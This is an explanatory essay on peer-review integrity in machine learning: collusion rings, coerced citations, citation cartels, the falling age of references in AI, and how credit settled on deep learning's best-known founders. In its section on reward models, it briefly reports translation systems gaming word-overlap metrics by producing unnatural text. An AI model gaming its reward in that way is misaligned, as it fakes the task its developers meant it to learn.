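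Stelmakh and colleagues describe an older study of a 2010 conference on measuring the internet. Among 109 long papers, the number of references to committee members had a correlation of 0.21 with acceptance. For references to people who had served on the committee the previous year but not in 2010, the correlation was 0.13. Those people had no say in the 2010 decisions, so the 0.13 must reflect something else, such as how well a paper fitted the conference. The difference between the two correlations may reflect bias, but with 109 papers it could easily be chance.

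### Citations that reviewers and editors demand

Some reviewers and editors ask for citations outright. Such a request may be reasonable, since reviewers know their own work and can see when an author has missed it. It becomes coercion when the reference adds nothing to the paper and the author fears rejection for refusing.

Most of the evidence comes from journals. In a 2017 survey by Fong and Wilhite, cited by Stelmakh and colleagues, 14.1% of about 12,000 researchers said that an editor had coerced them into citing the editor's journal. More than 40% said they would add unnecessary citations in advance if a journal was known for asking for them. In a smaller survey at an American environmental health institute, 22.7% of 220 researchers said that reviewers had asked them to add unnecessary references to the reviewers' own papers. Authors usually don't know who reviewed their papers, so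 some of these reviewers may have been recommending somebody else's work.

Studies of actual reviews are less alarming. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* found that 6% of reviews cited the reviewer's own work, and earlier studies had found between 3% and 15%. These low rates are compatible with the higher rates in surveys because researchers receive many reviews. At a 6% rate, an author who receives 30 reviews has an 84% chance of seeing at least one such citation. Many of those citations will be relevant.

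Authors often comply when reviewers ask them to cite the reviewers' own work. *A retrospective study investigating requests for self-citation during open peer review* looked at a general medical journal where reviewers sign their reports, and found that about a third of the citations reviewers requested were to their own work. Authors added about two thirds of these, compared with half of the other requested citations. One in five manuscripts gained at least one citation to a reviewer's work at that reviewer's request.

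These rates may not apply to machine learning conferences, where reviews are anonymous and authors have only days to respond. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* states that authors may cite only relevant publications and should keep self-citation to a minimum. The relevance requirement is hard to enforce because almost any paper on the same topic is arguably relevant.

### How a collusion ring works

The best-known account of a collusion ring is *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021), by the computer scientist Michael Littman. He described a ring that the organisers of an AI and machine learning conference discovered. He did not name the conference or the people involved, and the organisers' evidence is not public, but he wrote that he had no reason to doubt their conclusions.

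Members of the ring told one another the titles of their submissions, which defeated double-blind review. They hid their conflicts of interest and asked to review one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Those who were assigned the papers wrote very positive reviews, and some may have lobbied the senior reviewers in private. Members occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had learned. Some changed their own names in the conference system during the discussion, perhaps so that nobody would remember them for defending weak papers. Littman also hoped to encourage people to get out if senior researchers had trapped them into colluding.

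One friendly reviewer can affect whether a paper is accepted because acceptance is partly luck. In 2014, NeurIPS had two committees independently review a tenth of its submissions, and one committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other accepted. Many papers are evidently borderline enough for one enthusiastic review to decide the outcome.

Collusion rings exploit bidding, in which reviewers look through titles and abstracts and say which papers they want to review. Conferences need bids because software can't perfectly judge who is qualified to review a paper. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula used at AAAI, a large general AI conference. A program scores how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's past work, from 0 to 1, then raises that score to a power that depends on the bid: 1 for no bid,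 0.4 for "willing", 0.25 for "eager" and 20 for "not willing".

Suppose an expert has a score of 0.7 for a paper and doesn't bid, while a colluder with a score of 0.3 bids "eager". The expert's score stays at 0.7, but the colluder's rises to 0.3^0.25, or about 0.74, so the colluder moves ahead of the expert just by bidding.

### What conferences have found

Official statements since late 2025 confirm that collusion happens, although they give no names and no count of cases.

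The most serious incident was at ICLR in November 2025, when somebody exploited a bug in OpenReview, the website that runs the conference's reviewing, and spread author and reviewer names for more than 10,000 submissions. According to ICLR, there were soon signs of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers froze the discussion, restored every review to its pre-discussion state, and gave each paper a new area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends a decision. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reported that it had investigated every reported case of collusion, threats and harassment. Many came from outside the community, but the conference banned all offenders from within the community and rejected their submissions.

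These attempts followed a leak, so they don't show how common organised bidding is. NeurIPS (2026) acknowledges in its handbook that "a small number of reviewers" engaged in deceptive bidding in past years. Its penalties for collusion include rejecting all the papers a person has under consideration and giving the person's name to other conferences. ICML can also reject all of a colluding author's submissions.

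In a letter about its 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) wrote that it had received reports and supporting evidence of possible attempts to coordinate bids outside the reviewing system. It referred the reports to its ethics process, so the inquiry is still open and the attempts are unconfirmed.

A conference can publish numbers when violations are easier to establish. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. That number is much larger than any published figure for collusion, which is a different offence.

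The concern extends to the rest of computer science. A working group of the US-based Computing Research Association heard evidence that abuses of peer review had increased significantly. The group's chairs, Aiken and Amato, call the subversion of peer review the most immediate and serious current threat to research integrity in *New CRA Report Addresses Growing Integrity Concerns in Computing Research*.

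### Deals between strangers

Littman's colluders presumably knew one another, but some people now recruit partners in public. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes posts on WhatsApp, Telegram and X in which reviewers offer to bid on a stranger's submission and give it a high score in return for the same favour. Automatic conflict-of-interest checks miss these strangers because they have no joint papers or shared employer.

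It is puzzling that people keep deals to trade favourable reviews. Suppose a favourable review is worth 10 to the author who receives it, and the reviewer loses 1 in effort and risk by giving it. If both partners keep the deal, each gains 9. But whatever the other does, each is better off by 1 if they break the deal and review honestly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the temptation to break the deal would remain even if a favourable review were worth 1,000.

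Xing and Brian argue that repetition gives colluders a reason to keep their word. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, there is another conference deadline every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who cheated. Somebody who cheats saves 1 now but may lose 9 at each later conference. Language models make the deals easier to sustain because they make a convincing favourable review less work to write.

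In a simulated conference, a deal between two people raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points, close to the roughly 2.5 points from citing one reviewer at EC. The gain was this small partly because colluders often weren't assigned their partner's paper to review. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so a conference could be unfair to many authors without its readers noticing a drop in quality.

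Larger rings could gain far more if bids strongly influence who reviews each paper. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a ring of 20 people among 10,000 reviewers. Collusion won acceptance for 0.243% of the ring's papers when reviewers were assigned at random, and for 71% when the conference granted 30% of the members' bids on one another's papers. Both simulations depend on assumptions about how colluders behave, so they are better for comparing defences than for estimating how many papers rings get accepted.

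### Making collusion harder

The simplest deal creates a two-cycle, in which an author of paper A reviews paper B and an author of paper B reviews paper A. Cycle-free assignment forbids this. AAAI banned two-cycles in 2021, and for 2026 its assignment program heavily penalised those in which both reviewers had bid on each other's papers. Cui and colleagues report that the standard method would have produced 950 such cycles among the 22,495 papers in the first phase of reviewing. The new method produced none and kept 97.2% of the best possible match quality between papers and reviewers.

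Those 950 cycles weren't all corrupt deals, since two people who work on the same narrow problem will often want to read each other's papers. Preventing the cycles barely reduced the quality of the match. In a separate test, removing the penalty brought back 197 cycles and improved the match by only 0.1%, so most of the 2.8% loss must have come from other changes, such as choosing reviewers from different regions.

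Three people can evade a ban on pairs reviewing each other's papers (two-cycles) if Ana reviews Ben's paper, Ben reviews Carla's and Carla reviews Ana's. A conference could forbid three-cycles too, but then four people could form a ring, and each added restriction makes good assignments harder to find. For 2027, AAAI is forbidding two-cycles from mutual bids in its main assignment runs, discouraging those that arise without bids, and checking the reviews in any that remain for suspicious scores.

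Randomised assignment works against collusion rings of any size. The conference limits the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper, so a reviewer who bids "eager" on a paper may still not get it. Xing and Brian point out that this also damages trust among colluders. A colluder who gets no favourable review can't tell whether their partner broke the promise or bid on the paper and lost the draw. The drawback is that some papers don't get their best reviewer.

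Bids remained influential at AAAI 2026 despite these measures. Among the 16,010 reviewers who made at least one positive bid, more than half received only papers they had bid on. A colluder could bid on very few papers to improve the odds of being assigned a particular one, so some conferences ignore bids from people who make too few. Colluders can also influence assignments without bidding, by editing their list of publications or by adding sentences to a submission so that software matches it to a chosen reviewer.

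### Finding rings in the bids

Detection would let a conference punish colluders without worsening the assignment for everyone else. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether rings can be detected from bids. Nobody has a reliable record of real colluders' bids, so they added artificial rings to two datasets, one of real bids from a 2021 AI conference and one of realistic synthetic bids. They varied the size of the ring and how many of its members bid on one another's papers, then ran several programs that look for unusually dense groups.

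When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the group named by the best detection program overlapped with the true ring by 31% on average. This overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. A program that correctly named five of the ten colluders and wrongly accused five innocent people would score slightly higher, at 5/15, or 33%.

Collusion rings are hard to detect partly because honest specialists also bid on one another's papers. If an honest group has the same size and density as a ring, no program can tell them apart from those two features alone. But the programs also missed some rings that were denser than any honest group of their size, though they did better with larger rings. In the real bids, one program had an overlap of more than 50% for rings of at least 26 people who made at least 90% of the possible bids on one another, and another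 program did better.

In the two datasets, undetected rings got at least one of their members assigned to review up to 30% and 24% of their papers. Jecmen and colleagues looked for rings using only bids and authorship, so a program that also considered what people had published might detect them better. For example, it could flag a reviewer who is eager to review a paper far outside their field.

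Even a much better program would flag innocent people. AAAI 2026 had 24,854 reviewers in the first phase. Suppose 100 were colluding, and a program caught 80 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag about 248 honest reviewers, three quarters of everyone it flagged. A conference would need further evidence, such as messages or shared accounts, before it could fairly punish anybody.

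### Looking for citation cartels

The best evidence that citation cartels exist comes from journals. Journals want a high impact factor, which is the average number of citations in a year to papers they published in the previous two years. Journal Citation Reports, which publishes impact factors, has suspended journals for exchanging too many citations.

*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) presents CIDRE, a program for finding such groups. It starts from a randomised null model that keeps the usual flow of citations within and between research fields and roughly preserves how many citations each journal gives and receives. This means two physics journals are not suspicious just because they cite each other often. CIDRE keeps only the links that are too strong for the null model to explain. It then repeatedly discards journals that neither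 give nor receive at least about 15% of these excess citations within the group, until no more drop out.

The CIDRE algorithm searched 48,821 journals and found 12 of 22 groups of journals that Journal Citation Reports had suspended, 11 of them by the year of the suspension. Three standard community-detection algorithms matched none of the 22. CIDRE missed some groups because its database lacked the papers responsible, such as papers that journals later retracted.

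CIDRE also flagged 159 groups that had not been suspended. In more than half of them, a single paper or author supplied over 20% of the citations within the group. At least one group has an innocent explanation. Two crystallography journals cited one paper in a third journal 594 times because it described widely used software, and both journals required users of that software to cite it. In another group, two review articles supplied 233 citations to anthropology journals, as one would expect of articles that survey recent work.

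The ranking Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 averages six features for each community of computer science papers, including how densely the papers cite one another, how far that density exceeds what would be expected, how often citations are mutual, and how many citations are only background or passing mentions. An honest research community can easily score highly on several of these. For example, teams that posted related work at the same time may have updated their reference lists to cite each other.

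The score also compares communities with one another, so one will come first even if nobody has done anything wrong. The community ranked second has 22,125 papers, far too many for a secret agreement to be a plausible explanation. Gupta and colleagues checked that no single feature determines the ranking, and that removing citations within the top communities affects the network more than removing citations at random. Unlike Kojaku and colleagues, they did not test whether their method finds known cartels. A high rank is therefore a reason to check a community's references, but it does not prove that its members agreed to cite each other.

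There is very little public evidence of citation cartels in machine learning. No conference or professional body appears to have published a finding that a group of machine learning researchers traded citations. The Computing Research Association's working group lists manipulation of citation counts as a concern but made no specific recommendations about it. The lack of findings is only weak evidence that cartels are rare, because conferences check how reviewers behave and have little reason to investigate who cites whom after publication. Machine learning also has no equivalent of the list of suspended journals that researchers could use to test a program for detecting cartels.

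A citation cartel could help an ordinary career. Suppose twenty researchers each published five papers a year, and every paper included one unnecessary citation to each of the other members. Each researcher would gain 95 citations a year, a large gain for somebody with 300, although 19 irrelevant references in every paper would be hard to hide. For somebody with 100,000 citations, ten years of this would add less than 1%.

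## Why does older work drop out of reference lists?

Papers can lose credit without anybody treating their authors unfairly. As new work appears, researchers give a smaller share of their citations to older papers, and in AI this has happened unusually fast since the mid-2010s. People disagree about whether AI researchers have become careless about older work or have a much larger amount of recent work to cite.

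### How old are the references?

A citation's age is the citing paper's publication year minus the cited paper's. For a whole field, researchers usually average the ages within each reference list and then average across papers. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) does this for about 300,000 papers posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2022. The table shows the mean age in years for some arXiv categories.

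| arXiv category | 2013 | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 12.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Language | 10.9 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Vision | 9.5 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Average of these four | 12.2 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| Differential equations | 14.9 | 15.2 | 16.1 | 17.2 |

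The average age of references in AI papers fell from above 12 years to below 7, but the 2013 figure is probably too high. The "artificial intelligence" category had 1,383 papers that year and only 663 the next, and the mean age of its references dropped by more than five years. Perhaps somebody uploaded a backlog of old papers in 2013, whose references would look very old if dated from the upload. Without that category, the average fell from 10.5 years to 6.6, a drop of 37% rather than 45%. The decline had nearly stopped by 2020.

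Before this, references in AI had been getting older. *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (2015) found that the median age of the citations that AI journals received rose by about 0.1 years a year between 1997 and 2013.

No figure for the average age of cited papers across the whole field in 2025 or 2026 seems to be available, but *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives figures for narrower topics. In 2025, the average cited paper was 5.0 years old in research on evaluation metrics, which are programs that score the output of AI systems. It was 3.6 years old in research on reward models, which score a system's output during training. Reward models only became popular in the 2020s, so the lower figure partly reflects how new the topic is.

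The average age of references can fall without authors citing fewer old papers, if they cite more new ones. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, examined 71,568 papers on language research and found that the share of references at least ten years old fell from about 30% in 2014 to 17.5% in 2021. But reference lists grew by 42% over the same period, so the number of old references per paper fell by only about 17%. Lists have since stopped growing, at least at NeurIPS, where the average rose from about 11 references in 1987 to 61 in 2022, then fell to 55 in 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

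Old papers can gain citations while their share of all citations falls, because more papers are being written that could cite them. Yin and Wang (2017) found in *The Time Dimension of Science* that papers from 1970 across all the sciences received about 8% more citations in 2013 than in 2006.

### Neglect or growth?

Singh and colleagues worry about citational amnesia, which they define as "the tendency to not cite enough relevant good work from the past". They acknowledge that citation ages can't measure it directly, since only an expert can judge which old papers are good and relevant. Nguyen and Eger think falling citation ages are a natural result of rapid growth.

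A simple model shows how growth could have this effect. Suppose a field's output grows at a steady rate *g* per year, and authors pick their references at random from everything published so far. For every paper published this year, there are (1 + *g*)^(−*a*) papers from *a* years ago. The mean age of a reference is then

Σ *a*(1 + *g*)^(−*a*) / Σ (1 + *g*)^(−*a*) = 1/*g*,

where both sums run over *a* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If output grows by 8% a year, the mean age is 12.5 years. If it grows by 14.5%, the mean age is 6.9 years. Those are close to the AI averages for 2013 and 2022, although nobody in the model prefers new work.

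But the match is misleading, because each figure assumes growth has been steady for a very long time. When growth speeds up, the older papers can still be cited, so the mean age falls slowly. If growth had jumped from 8% to 14.5% in 2013, the mean age in 2022 would still have been 10.8 years. Even 25 years after the jump, it would be 7.8 years.

AI has grown much faster than 14.5%. Nguyen and Eger report that submissions to the main language conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, while language papers in their arXiv data rose from 219 to 7,133. The next table applies the model to language research, starting from the actual mean age of 10.9 years in 2013.

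| Assumed growth after 2013 | Rate per year | Predicted mean age in 2022 | Eventual mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.2% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Same as conference submissions | 19.8% | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| Same as arXiv papers | 47.3% | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The actual mean age in 2022 was 6.2 years, between the last two predictions. The arXiv figures surely overstate growth, because many researchers who were already publishing started posting their papers there. Conference submissions may understate it, because they leave out work sent elsewhere. So growth could account for anywhere from about half of the decline to all of it.

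Real authors don't choose references at random. Yin and Wang divided the citations to each year's papers by the number of papers published that year, which removes the effect of growth. Older papers still received fewer citations each, so they do lose appeal as they age. But old papers have an advantage under Price's rule, because they have had longer to collect the citations that attract more. A simulation in *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) also suggests that very fast growth can by itself make a field stagnate around established papers. The random-choice model also leaves out changes in technology. A new method may make an old one useless, in which case it is reasonable not to cite the old paper.

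#### Attempts to correct for growth

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, argue that growth is not the direct cause. They sampled papers from 20 fields and found that the share of references more than ten years old had fallen in many of them. From its peak, the share fell 12.8% in language research and 5.5% in machine learning, compared with an average of 2.2% across fields. They point out that many fields are growing without showing the same trend. But in the model, only an increase in the growth rate lowers the mean age, so fields growing at a steady rate are not evidence against the growth explanation.

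Wahle and colleagues also tried to correct for growth by dividing the mean age by the logarithm of the number of papers published. The adjusted age still fell, but this correction uses a field's size instead of its growth rate. In a field that grows by 8% every year, the mean age in the model stays at 12.5 years while the adjusted age keeps falling, even if citation habits don't change.

Their result for language research is also puzzling. The reported decline shrinks from 12.8% to 10.4% after the adjustment, but it should have grown if the number of papers was rising. The two percentages may describe different things, since the paper uses 12.8% for the share of old references in one place and for their mean age in another.

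In *Attention decay in science*, Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015) used a better correction for the growth in publishing, on papers in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics. They measured the time from each paper's most-cited year to the last year in which it got at least half as many citations. This interval got shorter over the decades, so papers seemed to be fading faster. But the number of new papers published in the discipline during the interval stayed roughly constant. For example, if a paper once faded over ten years while 100,000 others appeared, a later one might fade over five years while another 100,000 appeared.

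This suggests that growth was the main reason papers faded faster in those disciplines. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues caution that a discipline is a crude unit, because a paper mostly competes with others on its own topic. Their data also end in 2010. *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022) describes a 2017 study with a similar result for computer science, but that study predates most of the recent decline in AI.

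Researchers can also overlook older work as the literature grows. Someone with time to read 50 papers will miss more relevant work when there are 5,000 to choose from than when there are 500. *The Memory of Science* (2016) warns that the growing number of recent papers could make much older work harder to find, so that people reinvent it. The ages of cited papers don't show which relevant work was left out, so a direct test of neglect would ask experts to list the older work that a sample of papers should have cited, then check how much of it is missing and whether that amount has grown.

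### How credit moves to later papers

Growth in the number of papers would alone reduce the share of citations that go to any given older paper. It doesn't explain why credit for a particular idea often goes to someone who restated it.

People usually cite what they have read, and a recent survey or a popular paper may explain an old idea better than its inventor did. Suppose 1,000 papers a year use a method, and 700 of them cite only a survey that describes it. Readers can still find the inventor through the survey's reference list, but the inventor's citation count will be 700 lower than if those papers had cited the original work too. This can happen without any dishonesty. The displacement score that Li and colleagues used to look for multiple discoveries is high when papers cite a survey in place of the original work.

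Authors also find references in other papers' reference lists. Traag describes a model by Simkin and Roychowdhury in which authors pick about 10–15% of their references at random from the previous year's papers and copy the rest from those papers' lists. In this model, unlike in Price's, an older paper that nobody cited last year can never be cited again. *Theory of citing* (2011) shows that this copying is enough to make literature age, even without assuming that old work becomes less useful.

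If an influential paper leaves out the source of an idea, everyone who relies on its reference list may leave it out too, although people can still find the forgotten paper with a search engine. Language models may not help much. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that they suggest older papers than human authors choose, but also papers that already have many more citations. They are therefore more likely to recover a well-known paper than an obscure original.

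#### Too familiar to cite

An idea can also become so well known that nobody thinks it needs a citation. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Wahle and colleagues mention Newton's laws of motion as old knowledge that is still relevant, but Newton's original work now receives very few citations, as *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles* (2023) notes.

Newton gets credit even when nobody cites him, because his laws carry his name. Traag's example is the Nash equilibrium in game theory, which is named after the mathematician John Nash and so credits him even without a citation. Machine learning methods are rarely named after people, so once researchers stop citing the inventor, the method's name usually doesn't show who invented it. This matters most for people who were never famous. If a method becomes common knowledge through somebody else's paper, researchers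 may decide it no longer needs a citation before its inventor has become known.

When an existing method gets a new name, older work on it can drop out of reference lists much sooner than it otherwise would. Researchers who search for the new name may miss the earlier work and sincerely believe that the method began with the paper that named it.

### Reward models for text

Older work can drop out of reference lists within a few years. One example is the use of reward models to train language models, which Gehrmann traces to two lines of research.

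The earlier line of work came from machine translation. By 2016, several groups were training translation systems with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different outputs and learns to produce those that earn a high score, or reward. The score came from a metric that counted the words the output shared with a human translation. Systems learned to exploit such metrics by producing unnatural text that contained the right words. From 2018, researchers reduced this problem by using metrics that compared meaning, some of which were trained models.

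The other line began with games and robotics. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare examples of a system's behaviour, trained a model to predict their preferences, and used its predictions as the reward. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a research programme based on "reward models". OpenAI applied the method to summaries in 2020 and to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022.

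Earlier research already included the idea of training a text generator against an automatic judge of its output. The InstructGPT paper cites earlier work on dialogue and translation, including an article by Bahdanau and colleagues that Gehrmann lists among the early examples, so Gehrmann's claim that the paper has no references to that literature is too strong. But the paper covers all of this work in part of one sentence, and a reader could easily conclude that the method was used for games and robots before it was applied to language.

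Later papers on reward models have mostly followed work on rewards and reinforcement learning rather than research on metrics. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per year on each topic from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the papers they cited for typical words, such as "metric" or "reward". Almost 40% of the citations in papers on reward models went to work on rewards and reinforcement learning. Citations between that field and research on metrics made up less than 10%. The exact figures are unreliable, since a relevant paper may not use the expected word, but the gap is large.

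The second line of work made a real advance by learning the reward from human comparisons instead of counting shared words, and the researchers who developed it deserve credit for that. They may also have reached the general idea independently. But people now often cite their work for the whole method, including the part that translation researchers had already tried.

Overlooking the older field also causes practical problems. In one test, reward models must pick which of two translations people preferred. The test's makers concluded that difficult cases needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried any existing translation metric. Gehrmann tested a metric from 2022 that was far smaller than the language models they had used. For translations into Chinese, it chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the best language model. For translations into German, it was about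 as good as the best model (68% against 69%). It was much worse for translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, while the best models scored 71% and 77% respectively.

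## How did a small group come to be seen as the founders of deep learning?

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Journalists often call Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto), Yann LeCun (New York University) and Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal) the "godfathers" of the field. All three kept working on neural networks when most computer scientists doubted the approach, but so did many others who are much less famous.

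### An earlier defeat

Neural networks had been fashionable before. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple images. The main rival to neural networks was symbolic AI, in which programmers give a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols, such as statements in logic. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, published the book *Perceptrons*. They proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections can't learn some very simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

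The first wave of neural network research declined gradually, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on interviews and letters from the people involved. People often blame Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* for ending it, but by the mid-1960s their arguments were already circulating and other neural network groups were moving to different projects. Rosenblatt and his colleagues knew by then that single-layer networks were too limited and that more layers would help, but they couldn't find a good way to train them. The book offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about networks with more layers, yet many readers took it to condemn the whole approach. Rosenblatt, who had few allies left, died in a boating accident in 1971.

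Symbolic AI also had far more money. In *La revanche des neurones*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) cite an estimate that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from the US Air Force and the military research agency ARPA between 1964 and 1974.

Olazaran argues that a scientific controversy ends when one side has gathered more allies and resources than the other can match. In his view, people call the winning side technically superior because it won, so that superiority can't explain why it won. He applied this to the field's history in a 1996 article, arguing that the official story, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, was a result of symbolic AI's success as an institution.

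His own evidence suggests that technical problems mattered more than this theory allows. Rosenblatt's group couldn't train networks with several layers, and neural networks recovered in the 1980s once researchers had a method that worked. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks could learn useful things through backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to calculate how to change each connection. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s but, according to Olazaran, was too isolated to overcome resistance to it. Rumelhart and Hinton belonged to a well-funded group that had attracted researchers from symbolic AI. A working method was necessary, but it brought little recognition to someone without a group to promote it.

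### Two camps on a map

Cardon and colleagues also used citations to map the division between neural networks and symbolic AI. They describe the method in *Neurons spike back* (2018), the English version of their study. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a large database of research papers, for publications mentioning "artificial intelligence" and found 27,656. They took the 100 authors these publications cited most and linked two authors if the same publications often cited both, a relationship called co-citation. A program then looked for groups of authors with many links to one another.

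It found two groups. One contained the founders of symbolic AI, including Minsky, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. The other centred on Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton.

The map groups authors whom other people discuss together, whether or not those authors worked together or agreed. The neural network group includes Vladimir Vapnik and Leo Breiman, who are best known for rival methods of machine learning. The symbolic group includes the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, who attacked symbolic AI. Other people could link Hinton to LeCun even if neither had ever cited the other, so the map can't show whether the founders favoured one another.

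The centre of the map also doesn't match the three names in the newspapers. It includes Rumelhart, who died in 2011, and Cardon and colleagues don't mention Bengio when they describe it. The database may be part of the reason. Web of Science records normally give only the first author of each cited work, and Bengio is not the first author of some of his best-known papers. If Cardon and colleagues used the records in that form, a citation to a paper by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton would count only for LeCun.

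A second chart compares the influence of neural networks and symbolic AI over time. It uses 106,278 publications containing terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning", and 65,522 containing terms such as "expert system" or "Prolog", a programming language popular in symbolic AI. Symbolic AI led from the 1960s, and neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

That is surprising, because Hinton remembers the 1990s as the decade when interest in neural networks died. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he explained that other machine learning methods were easier for beginners and did as well or better on many problems. Both accounts could be right, because Web of Science covers engineers and scientists who used neural networks as a tool, whereas Hinton was talking about researchers who developed learning methods. Many of those researchers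 had turned to methods like Vapnik's, which the chart doesn't count as symbolic AI. The three were probably out of fashion in their own field, but many other people were publishing on neural networks.

### Friends on the fringe

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had known one another for a long time. According to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*, Hinton met LeCun at a conference in Paris in 1985 and later examined his thesis, although it was in French and Hinton could follow only the equations. LeCun then worked in Hinton's laboratory before joining Bell Labs, where Bengio also spent time.

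Hinton told the university that people in computer science and machine learning had become "thoroughly disenchanted" with neural networks. Stories of rejection by leading conferences and journals are a large part of the founders' reputation, but they mostly come from people who turned out to be right. Researchers whose unpopular ideas failed have similar memories but are rarely asked about them. To find out whether reviewers were unfair, we would need to compare their verdicts on neural network papers with those on papers about other methods that had equally good results. Hinton himself says the rival methods often worked just as well in the 1990s, so reviewers had some good reasons to be sceptical.

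In 2004 Hinton set up a programme at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together researchers from different universities. LeCun and Bengio joined, and the members met regularly. Each year they also met privately before a conference in Vancouver and discussed "all sorts of unpublished ideas". Hinton found these private meetings very useful because the group was small and nobody had to explain the basics.

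This was an invisible college in Price's sense. Its members heard about one another's work before anyone else and had good reason to cite it. In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, reposted as *What can a Deep Learning system do* (2015), LeCun jokingly called the three of them the "Deep Learning conspiracy". In the same sentence he named Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher, as part of the revival. The joke is not evidence that anyone agreed to trade citations, and regular meetings are enough to explain why the members' papers cite one another.

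### ImageNet

The group's big public success came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet competition. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from 1.2 million labelled examples. The team's entry, AlexNet, was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. LeCun had used such networks at Bell Labs to read handwriting.

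A French computer vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled that the best rival programs had error rates of about 27% and AlexNet had 17%. These figures are probably approximate, since they imply a 37% reduction, while the University of Toronto describes the result as almost halving the error. Either way, AlexNet's lead was far larger than the differences among its leading rivals, which were within one percentage point of one another.

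This result is hard to fit into Olazaran's theory. Vision researchers had been competing on the same images for two or three years and had already accepted the error rate as a fair measure. The newcomers won by that measure before they had many allies in computer vision. Vision researchers could still argue about what the result meant, and some apparently did so on the spot.

Credit for the win also spread to LeCun, who was in the audience but not on the winning team. He recalled that after the presentation Fei-Fei Li, a leading vision researcher at Stanford, asked him whether the team's models were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he replied that they were exactly the same. Hinton also credited him, telling the University of Toronto that the winner was "Yann's convolutional nets, with a few extra tricks".

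Krizhevsky received less of the fame, although a French researcher thought AlexNet would never have worked without Krizhevsky's extraordinary programming. This is the Matthew effect that the laureates quoted by Merton described, in which better-known coauthors get more of the credit for joint papers.

### Companies, a review and a prize

Technology companies soon wanted people who understood neural networks. Google hired Hinton and Facebook hired LeCun, while Bengio stayed in Montréal. (LeCun has since moved on, and Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, introduces him as executive chairman of AMI Labs.)

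In 2015 the three published a nine-page review called "Deep learning" in *Nature*, one of the most widely read scientific journals. They explained the main methods to scientists in other fields and included a short history that credited researchers brought together by CIFAR with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006. Many readers would have learned about both the field and its history from this review.

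The three then shared the 2018 Turing Award for turning deep neural networks into "a critical component of computing", in the words printed with their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). The Association for Computing Machinery gives the award. Google, Hinton's employer at the time, paid for the $1 million prize, which could look bad, but there seems to be no evidence that it influenced the choice.

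Their citation counts are now enormous. On 27 October 2025, Mila announced in *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist* (2025) that Bengio was the first living scientist to pass one million citations on Google Scholar. That was about twice LeCun's total in the data Frahm and Shepelyansky used.

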